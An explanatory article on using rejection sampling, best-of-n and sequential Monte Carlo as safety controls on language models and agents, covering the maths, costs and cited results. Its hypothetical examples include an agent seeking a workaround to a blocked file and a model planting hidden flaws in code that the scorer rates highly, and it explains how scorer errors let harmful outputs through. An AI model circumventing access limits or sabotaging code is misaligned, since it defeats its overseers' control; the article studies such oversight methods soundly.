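# Best-of-n, rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo as safety controls on language models and agents

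## What does it mean to control a model by sampling and selecting?

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The same request can therefore produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Control by sampling and selecting uses this variation. A developer has the model write several candidates, scores each for safety with a separate program, and passes on only those that score well. This doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

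Rejection sampling, the simplest method of this kind, draws complete outputs until one passes a check. Best-of-n draws a set number of outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects while the outputs are still being written. It runs several unfinished texts side by side, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Researchers have mostly used SMC on language models to get better mathematics, valid code or higher task scores, so its value as a safety control needs separate evidence. It is also an open question whether selection is harder for a model to evade than editing of its text.

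### The distribution a model defines

The probabilities of single tokens multiply. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, and "cat" a probability of 0.2 after "The", then an output begins "The cat" with probability 0.1. Carrying the multiplication through to the last token gives a probability for every complete output x:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Together these numbers make up the base distribution, the probabilities that the model assigns, before any selection, to its possible outputs for a given prompt. A commercial chatbot's base distribution already reflects any safety training its developer gave it.

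*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the same distribution over sequences whose elements can be blocks of text larger than a token. A block could be a sentence of reasoning or a single action by an agent. The whole sequence, called a trajectory, can be a chain of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer) together with its answer, or an agent's thoughts and actions together with what it observes in response. Part of the randomness in an agent's trajectory comes from outside the model, for example from a website or a software tool, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) includes those responses in the distribution over trajectories.

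A single transcript is weak evidence about a model. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a model defines a distribution over many chains of thought, so a reader who studies one has studied only a single sample. On this view, whether a model is safe on a given prompt depends on how much probability it assigns to harmful trajectories.

### Reweighting by a score

A safety scorer is any classifier, reward model or judge model that rates an output, or part of one, for harm. (A reward model is a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer; a judge model is a second language model with instructions to grade.) Let s(x) be the score, zero or higher, with higher meaning safer. The target distribution is the base distribution reweighted by that score:

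σ(x) = p(x) · s(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x) · s(x) over all possible outputs.

Dividing by Z, the normalising constant, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Z is also the average score of the model's outputs before any selection.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the target in this form and stress that each prompt has its own Z, which is a sum of too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens. Sampling methods can draw texts from the target, at least approximately, without computing this sum.

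A yes-or-no scorer gives 1 to a safe output and 0 to any other, so Z is the probability that one fresh output passes, and the target is the base distribution given that the output passed. Other distributions also pass every time, such as a model that only repeats one approved sentence. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that, of all the distributions that always pass, the target is the closest to the base model. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) equals −log Z, which is zero when every output passes and grows without limit as passing outputs get rarer. If no output can pass, Z is zero and the target is undefined, so a deployed system needs a fallback, such as a fixed refusal.

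### A two-step example

Suppose an agent finds it can't access a file it needs. It first writes "ask for permission" with probability 0.7 or "look for a workaround" with probability 0.3, then finishes its plan. The finished plan is harmful with probability 0.1 if it began with asking and 0.8 if it began with a workaround. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| First step | Finished plan | Base probability | Target probability |
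|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for permission | Safe | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.69 = 0.913 |
| Ask for permission | Harmful | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0 |
| Look for a workaround | Safe | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.69 = 0.087 |
| Look for a workaround | Harmful | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0 |

Without selection, the agent produces a harmful plan with probability 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31. The remaining 0.69 is Z for a scorer that makes no mistakes. Selection also changes how plans tend to start, even though the scorer evaluates only finished plans. Among the plans that pass, 91.3% start by asking for permission and 8.7% start with a workaround. These two kinds of safe plan stay in the same 10.5 to 1 ratio as before selection.

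Working forwards gives the same figures. The chance of a safe ending is 0.69 before the agent has written anything, 0.9 once it has written "ask for permission" and 0.2 once it has written "look for a workaround". Multiplying the base probability of 0.7 by 0.9/0.69 gives 0.913, and multiplying 0.3 by 0.2/0.69 gives 0.087. Golowich and colleagues use the term value function for the expected final score given a partial text. At each step of a trajectory of any length, multiplying the base probability by the ratio of the new value to the previous one gives the target probability. With exact values, one could sample directly from the target, step by step, without discarding anything. Nobody knows the exact values for real text, so SMC applies estimates to a set of partial outputs, called particles.

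Blocking bad continuations as they come up gives a different result from conditioning on the whole text. Suppose the agent takes its first step freely and is then prevented from reaching any harmful ending. Every plan is now safe, but 30% of them begin with a workaround, compared with 8.7% in the target distribution. In real text, this distortion can lead to dead ends. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model had to continue a sentence about the US Federal Reserve without using any word longer than five letters. A filter on each next token produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The filter allowed "mortg" because it has only five letters, but nothing sensible could follow it. Conditioning on the whole text avoids this by making such openings less likely.

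A graded score gives a softer target. A common choice is s(x) = exp(r(x)/β), where r is a reward and β sets how much the reward counts. If the safe plans in the example get a reward of 1 and the harmful ones get 0, the harmful share drops from 31% to about 14% at β = 1 and about 6% at β = 0.5. It never reaches zero because the target itself gives harmful plans some probability, so better sampling won't eliminate them.

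Scorer errors have a similar effect. If the scorer approves one harmful plan in ten and wrongly blocks none of the safe ones, a draw passes with probability 0.69 + 0.031 = 0.721, and about 4.3% of the approved plans are harmful. Z is now the probability that the scorer approves a plan, which is higher than the 0.69 probability that the plan is safe. Drawing more candidates and choosing at random among the approved ones would not change the 4.3%.

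### Retraining, steering vectors and editing

Selection is one of several ways to change what a model does. Retraining alters the weights and so replaces the base distribution. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative as steering a frozen model while it generates, which avoids the computation needed for repeated weight updates. But selection requires extra computation for every answer, while retraining is done once. The selector is also separate from the model, so anyone who runs the weights without it gets the base distribution.

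Kim and colleagues give two theoretical arguments that retraining alone is not enough. The first is that fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, never brings the probability of any output to exactly zero, because the last stage of the network gives every token some probability. They also prove, under the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, that there are models and checks whose target no efficient token-by-token model can match. In their construction, a model writes a hard puzzle and then guesses the answer, and the check passes only correct guesses. An efficient model that matched the target would provide a quick way to tell which puzzles have an answer. I don't think either result shows that retraining is much worse in practice. A probability of one in a billion may be close enough to zero, and a selector whose scorer misses some bad outputs can let them through far more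 often than that.

Retraining also requires access to the weights, which the companies behind the strongest models rarely give. Hwang and colleagues avoid this obstacle by leaving the closed model unchanged and sampling from an approximation to the target of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. That target has the exponential form above. They measured task reward, not safety, in simulated shopping, science and crafting environments.

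Activation steering intervenes inside the network. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and the method adds to them a fixed vector that researchers have associated with some behaviour, such as refusing or being concise. This also changes other behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open-weight models and had a judge model score the outputs on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. The typical effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Some effects ran in opposite directions depending on which behaviour was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced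 thoroughness.

Selection has side effects too. In the two-step example, it raised the share of plans that begin by asking for permission, although the scorer did not measure this. But those shifts follow from associations already in the base distribution, and the unmodified model wrote every selected text.

Editing gives up that last property. An overseer who dislikes a sentence in a chain of thought can delete it, write a better one and let the model continue from there. The new sentence is off-policy, meaning that it was put into the model's context but not sampled there by the model. On-policy text is text that the model sampled from the context in which it appears. A sentence that the same model sampled in a different context is therefore also off-policy, and Macar and colleagues group such transplanted sentences with handwritten ones and those from other models. They use a slightly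 looser test, which is whether the model could plausibly have produced the text at that point.

Plausibility matters because a model's next-token probabilities depend on the preceding words, not on who wrote them. If an editor inserts text that the model often writes at that point, the model continues as if it had written the text itself. If the editor inserts a stilted warning that the model would produce once in a billion runs, the model has to continue from text it would almost never write. In experiments on blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, Macar and colleagues found that sampled replacements changed behaviour more than inserted ones.

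### From radar tracking to language models

The particle methods come from tracking. In *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993) introduced the bootstrap filter to track a moving object from noisy measurements when the usual equations did not apply. They represented their uncertainty as a set of random samples, each a guess at the object's position and speed. At every time step, the filter moved each guess forward, weighted it by how well it fitted the new measurement, and drew a new set in proportion to the weights. In one simulation, a fixed observer could measure only the direction of the target. The extended Kalman filter, the standard method of the time, lost the target after 13 of 24 steps, while the bootstrap filter with 4,000 samples kept tracking it. Gordon, Salmond and Smith also warned that the samples may collapse to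 a single value.

Others were working on the idea at about the same time. *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter* (Johansen, 2023) lists a 1992 conference paper with essentially the same idea and technical reports by Pierre Del Moral and co-authors from 1992 and 1993. Statisticians later extended the method from tracking to sampling from almost any distribution. Text requires this extension because a plan may be judged only once it is complete, whereas a radar operator gets a measurement at every step. Researchers used particle and related sampling methods in language processing well before chatbots existed, and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from 2011 to 2018.

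A second line of work came from the training of chatbots. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn high reward while penalising departure from the original model. They showed that the ideal result of this training is a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The product of the two is the target distribution with the exponential score. Training approximates that target by changing the model's weights, while rejection sampling samples from a target by discarding drafts. Their account separates choosing a target from sampling it, so a developer can fail either by picking a score that misses what matters or by picking a good score and approximating its target badly.

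SMC for large language models followed in 2023, when Lew and colleagues used it to impose constraints such as a limit on word length. A year later Zhao and colleagues trained networks to estimate, from a partial text, how the finished text would score. In one application, they used SMC to deliberately draw undesirable outputs from a model, rather than prevent them, as material for safety training and for finding weaknesses. By 2026 Golowich and colleagues had proved bounds on the sampling error of SMC with a finite number of particles. They tested the theory on mathematics problems and on making a model under one prompt imitate itself under another. In the mathematics tests, better estimates of the value function did not reliably come with more correct answers.

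## How do rejection sampling and best-of-n work, and what do they cost?

Rejection sampling and best-of-n both evaluate an output only after it is complete. Rejection sampling uses an amount of compute that varies from prompt to prompt, while best-of-n uses a fixed amount. However, best-of-n always returns an answer, even if every candidate is harmful.

### Rejection sampling

For a scorer with values between 0 and 1, the algorithm has three steps:

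1. Draw a complete output x from the base distribution.
2. Accept x with probability s(x). A yes-or-no scorer accepts every output it rates 1 and no others.
3. Return x if accepted. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

A score that can exceed 1, such as the exponential one, needs dividing by its maximum first.

This procedure samples the target distribution exactly. In any one round, the chance of drawing x and accepting it is p(x) · s(x). These chances add up to Z over all outputs, so a round fails with probability 1 − Z. The algorithm can return x in the first round, in the second after one failure, and so on, which gives a total probability of

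p(x) · s(x) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(x) · s(x) / Z.

The right-hand side is the target σ(x), so 91.3% of the returned plans in the agent example start by asking for permission. The algorithm reaches this proportion without computing Z or estimating how an unfinished plan will end.

A similar argument gives the expected number of draws, m. The algorithm always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − Z it rejects that draw and starts again. So m = 1 + (1 − Z) · m, which gives m = 1/Z. With Z = 0.69, that is 1.45 draws. If one output in a thousand is safe, it takes 1,000 draws on average, but there is a 37% chance that 1,000 draws produce nothing safe, and a 99% chance of success takes about 4,600.

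A deployed system therefore needs a cap on the number of draws, after which it abstains, for example by returning a fixed refusal. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves that with a cap of R draws, the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ and the outputs it does return still follow the target exactly. With a cap of four, the example agent abstains 0.9% of the time. If only one output in a thousand is safe, a system with a cap of 100 still abstains on 90% of requests.

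Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used rejection sampling as a safety filter, capped at 100 draws per sentence. Their model added one sentence to a short story excerpt, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. They set the classifier so strictly that it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. During sampling it rejected 50% to 60% of all candidates, so each accepted sentence took 2 to 2.5 draws on average. Human raters found the filtered sentences about as good as unfiltered ones, so the false alarms mainly added computation. Stories have many acceptable next sentences, though, and a strict filter could reduce quality more on tasks with few good answers.

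### When the scorer lets some harm through

The earlier scorer passes all safe plans and one harmful plan in ten, so 4.3% of the returned plans are harmful, and drawing more candidates doesn't lower that share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula that shows why. If candidates are independent, the probability of returning a good answer within N draws is the chance that at least one candidate passes multiplied by the scorer's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good. N affects only the first factor. Iyengar tested the formula on mathematics, science questions and code, but the algebra is the same for safety.

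Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming problems. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked them against a larger hidden set. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the standard tests, and some of these models, even with unlimited attempts, could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong program returned, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the standard tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

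Safety filters have the same weakness. The 4.3% figure holds for a prompt on which 69% of plans are safe. On a prompt where one plan in a thousand is safe, the same scorer accepts the safe plan and about 100 harmful ones out of every thousand, so 99% of the plans it returns are harmful. Because it accepts harmful plans, it needs only about 10 draws on average, compared with 1,000 for a perfect scorer, which makes the system look efficient. A tight cap on the number of draws helps. With one draw, the system returns a harmful plan 10% of the time and otherwise abstains, while with ten draws it returns a harmful plan 65% of the time.

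Adding a second check would cut the harmful share from 4.3% to about 0.4% if it made mistakes at the same rate as the first but independently, because only one harmful plan in a hundred would pass both. In practice the mistakes overlap. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were marked correct by at least six of eight judge models.

A stricter threshold is another remedy. If it passed half of the safe plans and 1% of the harmful ones, 0.9% of the accepted plans would be harmful, and each answer would take 2.9 draws on average. Extra computation can improve safety in this way, provided that the scorer's highest ratings are its most reliable. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that results at a lenient threshold generally cannot show whether this condition holds. Two scorers that perform identically when they accept most outputs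 can perform very differently when they accept few.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n complete outputs independently, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. With a perfect scorer, it fails only when all n outputs are harmful. For the example agent and n = 4, the probability of this is 0.31⁴, or about 0.9%. Rejection sampling capped at four draws finds no safe output in the same 0.9% of cases, but it then abstains, whereas best-of-four returns a harmful plan. A developer can make best-of-n abstain too by requiring the winner to reach a minimum score.

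The table shows both methods applied to the example agent. Every column except the last uses the scorer that passes a tenth of harmful plans.

| Draws allowed | Rejection sampling: safe | Rejection sampling: harmful | Rejection sampling: abstains | Best-of-n: harmful | Best-of-n with a perfect scorer: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 3.1% | 27.9% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 88.3% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 9.6% |
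| 4 | 95.1% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| No limit | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% |

These figures describe repeated draws on one prompt, and applying them to an average over many prompts can mislead. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of attempts on a set of mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. Similarly, if a model is harmful 31% of the time because it is always harmful on 31% of prompts, best-of-four would leave the rate at 31%.

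With a yes-or-no scorer, best-of-n picks at random among the candidates that pass, so its output follows the target distribution whenever at least one candidate passes. Most scorers give graded scores, and with these, best-of-n and rejection sampling differ. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change which candidate it picks. This suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. Rejection sampling with a fixed threshold requires more of the scorer, because a score of 0.8 has to mean roughly the same thing on every prompt.

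As n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects the outputs that score highest, including those the scorer overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n's results can get worse once n is too large.

Choosing purely for safety also tends to favour refusals. Chittepu and colleagues therefore rank candidates by r − λc, where r is a helpfulness reward, c is a harm score and λ sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. They choose λ on a small set of prompts so that the expected harm score of the target distribution stays within a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, it can still allow a few very harmful answers if the others are harmless enough.

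### How far best-of-n can move a model

Best-of-n can return a particular text only if that text is among the n draws. The chance of this is at most n times the chance of getting it in a single draw, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The same limit holds for any group of outputs, however bad the scorer is.

A second limit concerns the average shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the distribution after selection and p is the base distribution, then

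KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all outputs x of q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)).

The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the factor by which selection changed an output's probability, taken over the selected system's outputs. Since no factor exceeds n, the divergence can't exceed log n.

A closer look gives a tighter limit. Suppose there are no ties and every single output is very unlikely. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. All n draws rank at or below u with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n · uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 4, the very best output becomes four times as likely and the median one half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

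log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which researchers had long quoted as the exact divergence, is an upper limit. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. The formula is accurate when n draws are unlikely to contain the same text twice, as is usual for long answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) connects the two limits through the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give increasing weight to the largest changes. The limit for this family starts at the KL formula and rises to log n, the logarithm of the n-times limit.

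For safety, the n-times limit is more useful than the limit on KL divergence. Suppose a model plants a hidden flaw in its code once in a million answers, and the scorer gives the flawed code its highest score. Best-of-100 will return flawed code at most once in 10,000 answers. A limit on KL divergence alone would not ensure this. Raising a one-in-a-million output to one in twenty takes a divergence of only about 0.49, less than the 0.64 that the formula gives for best-of-four.

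Neither limit makes a harmful model safe. The unmodified agent has zero divergence from itself and is harmful 31% of the time. Four times that rate is more than 100%, so the n-times limit rules nothing out there. The n-times limit also applies to good outputs. If only one answer in a thousand is safe, best-of-ten returns a safe one at most 1% of the time. Rejection sampling without a cap has no such fixed limit. With a yes-or-no scorer, it makes accepted outputs 1/Z times as likely, or 1,000 times as likely on that prompt.

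Rejection sampling with a cap of R draws can make any output at most R times as likely as it is in a single draw, for the same reason as best-of-n. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a safety method that needs no scorer. In each round, their algorithm picks one of several models at random, draws an output from it, and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to that output. The algorithm is likely to accept the output if even the lowest of these probabilities are close to the average, and unlikely to accept it if only one model favours it. If no output is accepted in R rounds, the system abstains. They prove that the risk of harm is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models in the group, where the user sets s in advance. The proof covers harms that no inspection of the output could reveal, such as a secret message in an innocent-looking picture. But even harmless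 language models may assign very different probabilities to the same text, which makes the system abstain often. Their experiments used synthetic distributions and image generation.

### Tokens, memory and waiting time

For answers of about L tokens, best-of-n always generates n · L tokens, while rejection sampling generates L/Z on average. On the example agent, rejection sampling with a perfect scorer and a cap of four draws uses an average of 1.44 draws per request, compared with four for best-of-four. Dorner and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that rejection sampling is more accurate for the same average computation, and they confirm this on mathematics problems. Rejection sampling stops once it has an acceptable answer, while best-of-n keeps drawing even on easy prompts.

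Every candidate also needs scoring. A small classifier adds little compute, but a large judge model that reasons about each output can use as much compute as generating it.

Best-of-n has an advantage in waiting time because a server can generate its independent candidates in parallel. The wait is roughly the time taken by the slowest candidate, plus scoring. Plain rejection sampling draws one output at a time, so its average wait grows as 1/Z and is hard to predict. Dorner and colleagues note that a developer can control the budget only indirectly, through the threshold. A compromise is to draw in batches and return the first accepted output in a fixed order, since returning whichever finishes first would favour short answers. Both methods also prevent a chatbot from showing its answer word by word, because the check needs the complete answer.

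Drawing candidates in parallel takes memory because the model keeps a store of intermediate results, the KV cache, for each unfinished text, and each cache grows with every token. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) say in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that practical values of n range from 4 to 128. They add that matching the best retraining methods may take 1,000 to 60,000 candidates, which would require dozens or hundreds of processors.

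### Stopping poor candidates early

Much of this computation produces candidates that look bad from the start. Sun and colleagues give the example of a request for the best way to hack into a bank account. One answer began by warning that this is illegal, and another by explaining how hackers usually begin. A reward model scored the first answer 2.92 when it was unfinished and 8.19 when it was finished. It scored the second −1.88 and then −0.50.

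Sun and colleagues' method, speculative rejection, starts with far more candidates than the processor's memory could hold if all were completed, for example 5,000. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished texts and the algorithm drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. The rest continue until memory fills again. The algorithm returns the finished text with the highest score. In tests on general instructions, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one, with similar waiting times. They measured reward and answer quality but did not test whether harmful answers became rarer.

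The saving depends on how well early scores predict final ones. For one prompt with 1,000 candidates, Sun and colleagues calculated that stopping low-scoring candidates after 256 tokens could have saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the best answer. But they found the right cut-off using the finished answers, which a running system doesn't have. Early scores can also mislead because most reward models are trained on complete answers and a text can turn harmful late. In the agent example, stopping every plan that begins with a workaround would lose the safe plans among them, which make up 8.7% of the target distribution.

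The n-times limit is also looser, because an output can come from any of the texts that the algorithm started. With 5,000 starts, an output may become up to 5,000 times as likely, even if the algorithm finishes only a handful of texts.

Early checks can be fast. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) describes a pruning module that reads the KV cache the model has already built, so it doesn't have to process the text again. It scored a batch in 0.20 seconds.

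Speculative rejection leaves fewer texts running after each cut, whereas SMC replaces the discarded texts with copies of the remaining ones, which then continue in different ways. Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with best-of-n on a set of mathematics problems, using 32 particles for SMC and 32 complete samples for best-of-n. They ran each method 100 times per problem, and SMC was more accurate on most of the problems.

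## How does sequential Monte Carlo steer a text while it is being written?

Copying promising texts and dropping the others could distort the target distribution, because an early judgement may turn out to be wrong. SMC corrects for this by giving each particle a weight and updating that weight as the text grows.

### The algorithm

An SMC run with K particles starts with K empty texts after the same prompt. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, divide each round into three steps:

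1. Extend: the model adds a token, or a longer block of text, to every particle.
2. Reweight: the algorithm gives each particle a weight, which is higher if the new text has made a good final score more likely.
3. Resample: the algorithm draws K particles from the current set, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and then makes all the weights equal. It can draw the same particle several times. A particle with twice the average weight gets two copies on average, and a particle with zero weight disappears.

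The rounds continue until every text is complete. The algorithm then returns one, drawn with probability proportional to its final weight. If all the final weights are zero, it has nothing to return, so a deployed system needs a fallback here too. Resampling here only copies text that the model has already written, whereas studies of reasoning often use the word to mean regenerating text from a chosen point.

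Zhao and colleagues give the weight for one step as a product of two ratios:

wₜ = [p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / g(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)] · [ψₜ(x₁…xₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(x₁…xₜ₋₁)]

Here g is the proposal, the distribution from which the algorithm draws the new text. The first ratio corrects for any difference between the proposal and the base model. If the proposal produces a token twice as often as the base model would, the ratio halves the weight of particles that contain it. When the base model is the proposal, the ratio is 1.

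The second ratio contains the twist function ψ (psi), which estimates from a partial text the score its completions will receive. The ratio compares the estimate after the new text with the estimate before it. The starting value ψ₀ can be any constant, such as 1, and at the last step the real score s(x) replaces ψₜ.

The optimal twist is the expected final score of a partial text when the base model writes the rest:

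ψₜ*(x₁…xₜ) = sum over all continuations of p(continuation | x₁…xₜ) · s(complete text)

Golowich and colleagues call this quantity the value function. SMC systems estimate it, for example with a process reward model, a network trained to score partial solutions.

### Ten particles on the two-step example

Suppose we run sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles on the agent that can't access its file, using the base model as the proposal. In a typical run, the agent asks for permission in seven particles and looks for a workaround in three. The optimal twist for each particle is its chance of a safe ending, which is 0.9 if the agent asks for permission and 0.2 if it looks for a workaround.

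| | Ask for permission | Look for a workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Particles after the first step | 7 | 3 |
| Weight of each particle | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total weight | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of the weight | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Average number after resampling | 9.13 | 0.87 |

Before the agent finishes any plan, resampling raises the share of plans in which it asks for permission from 0.7 to 0.913, the share in the target distribution. Once the agent has completed all ten plans, on average 0.913 × 0.1 + 0.087 × 0.8, or about 16%, are harmful, compared with 31% without SMC.

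The final weights remove the remaining 16%, because a harmful plan scores 0 and gets no weight. A safe plan gets 1/0.9 = 1.11 if it began by asking and 1/0.2 = 5 if it began with a workaround. The larger weight makes up for the resampling step, which dropped most of the workarounds before it was clear how they would end. If the algorithm ignored the weights and picked safe plans at random, only about 2% of them would begin with a workaround, instead of the 8.7% in the target.

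### Why a poor twist function leaves the target unchanged

The product of a text's weights over all its steps is p(x) · s(x) / g(x), with ψ₀ = 1. The twist ψ₁ cancels because it is in the numerator at the first step and in the denominator at the second, and every later twist cancels the same way. This product is the weight that turns draws from the proposal into draws from the target. Resampling doesn't change this result, because it replaces a particle's weight with a number of copies that matches the weight on average.

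Suppose the twist function has the example backwards and gives 0.2 to asking and 0.9 to workarounds. After resampling, only 34% of the particles ask for permission, and 56% of the completed plans are harmful. But the final weights are 5 for a safe plan that began by asking and 1.11 for one that began with a workaround. With many particles, the weighted plans again split 91.3% to 8.7% between asking and workarounds. The bad twists make the run less efficient, because more than half of the plans are useless and a few of the others carry most of the weight.

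With few particles, the result is only approximate, even if the twists are exact. This table averages over all the first steps that the particles might take:

| Particles | Share asking for permission after resampling | Harmful plans before the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 16.7% |
| Very many | 91.3% | 16.1% |

A single particle has no others to compete with, so SMC with one particle is simply the base model.

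An SMC run also estimates Z, which is how often the unmodified model would pass the check on that prompt. Zhao and colleagues show that the product of the average weights from each step is an unbiased estimate of Z, meaning it is right on average. This holds for any number of particles, however poor the twists are. In the typical run above, the first average is 6.9/10 = 0.69 and the second is 1 on average, so their product is 0.69 on average.

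A twist of exactly zero does not cancel. It permanently removes a particle, along with any safe texts that would have followed from it. Loula and colleagues therefore assume that a partial text scores zero only if all its continuations do. A rule that gave zero to every workaround would break this condition and lose the 8.7% of target plans that begin with one.

Some systems also change the target by not dividing by the earlier twist. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) by default multiplies each step's reward into the weight. The resulting target favours texts in which every step scored well, so mistakes in the intermediate scores no longer cancel. For the example agent, this rule would count the 0.9 and 0.2 as part of the score, and the share of safe plans that begin with a workaround would again fall to about 2%.

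### Building the twist into the next-token probabilities

With the base model as the proposal, the model spends computation on openings that resampling then drops. A better proposal makes such openings less likely from the start. The twist-induced proposal multiplies the base probability of each possible next token by the twist of the text that would result:

g(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · ψₜ(x₁…xₜ) / (the sum of the same product over all possible next tokens)

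With exact twists, each particle in the example takes the step of asking for permission with the target probability of 0.913. Every particle then has the same weight, 0.69, whichever step it took, so resampling has nothing to correct. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given twist function, this proposal minimizes the variance of the weights at the next step.

The twist-induced proposal requires the model's probability for every possible next token, which a commercial interface that returns only text doesn't supply. SMC doesn't need these probabilities if it uses the base model as its proposal, but the interface must let the model continue from a given partial text. Golowich and colleagues describe a variant that gets the effect of the twist-induced proposal from samples alone. It draws a next block from the base model and accepts it with a probability proportional to the ratio of the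 new twist to the old one. If it rejects the block, it draws another, and the computation used for the rejected block is wasted.

The twist function also has to rate every candidate token. Zhao and colleagues design theirs to rate the whole vocabulary in a single pass through the network. A separate judge model would have to score 100,000 slightly different texts for each token written. Loula and colleagues therefore use fast and slow checks differently. When their model writes database queries, a fast grammar check shapes the proposal, while a slower check that the named columns belong to the tables in the query affects only the weights.

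In their system, each weight also includes the share of the model's next-token probability that the fast check allows. This helps with dead ends such as "mortg", the fragment that Lew and colleagues got by filtering out long words. After "mortg", the model puts most of its probability on a continuation that the filter forbids, so the allowed share is tiny. The weight drops sharply, and resampling replaces the particle with one that can still finish its sentence.

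### How often to resample

A step of the algorithm can be a token, a sentence, a line of code or a stage of an argument. Scoring after every token takes a lot of computation, and many scorers don't work on fragments. Golowich and colleagues used blocks of 64 tokens for one set of mathematics problems and 128 for harder ones, because calls to the reward model took most of the computation. They also found that the reward model gave unreliable scores when a text broke off mid-sentence or mid-formula, so they cut each block back to its last full stop, line break or similar mark.

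In their Python task, Loula and colleagues resampled after every particle had completed a new line, however many tokens that took, so that the algorithm compared programs at the same stage. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science questions, on the grounds that a reward model needs a long stretch of reasoning before its scores mean much, and blocks of 64 for code. With the paper's limit of 3,072 tokens, a full-length answer gets six checks in mathematics and science and 48 in code.

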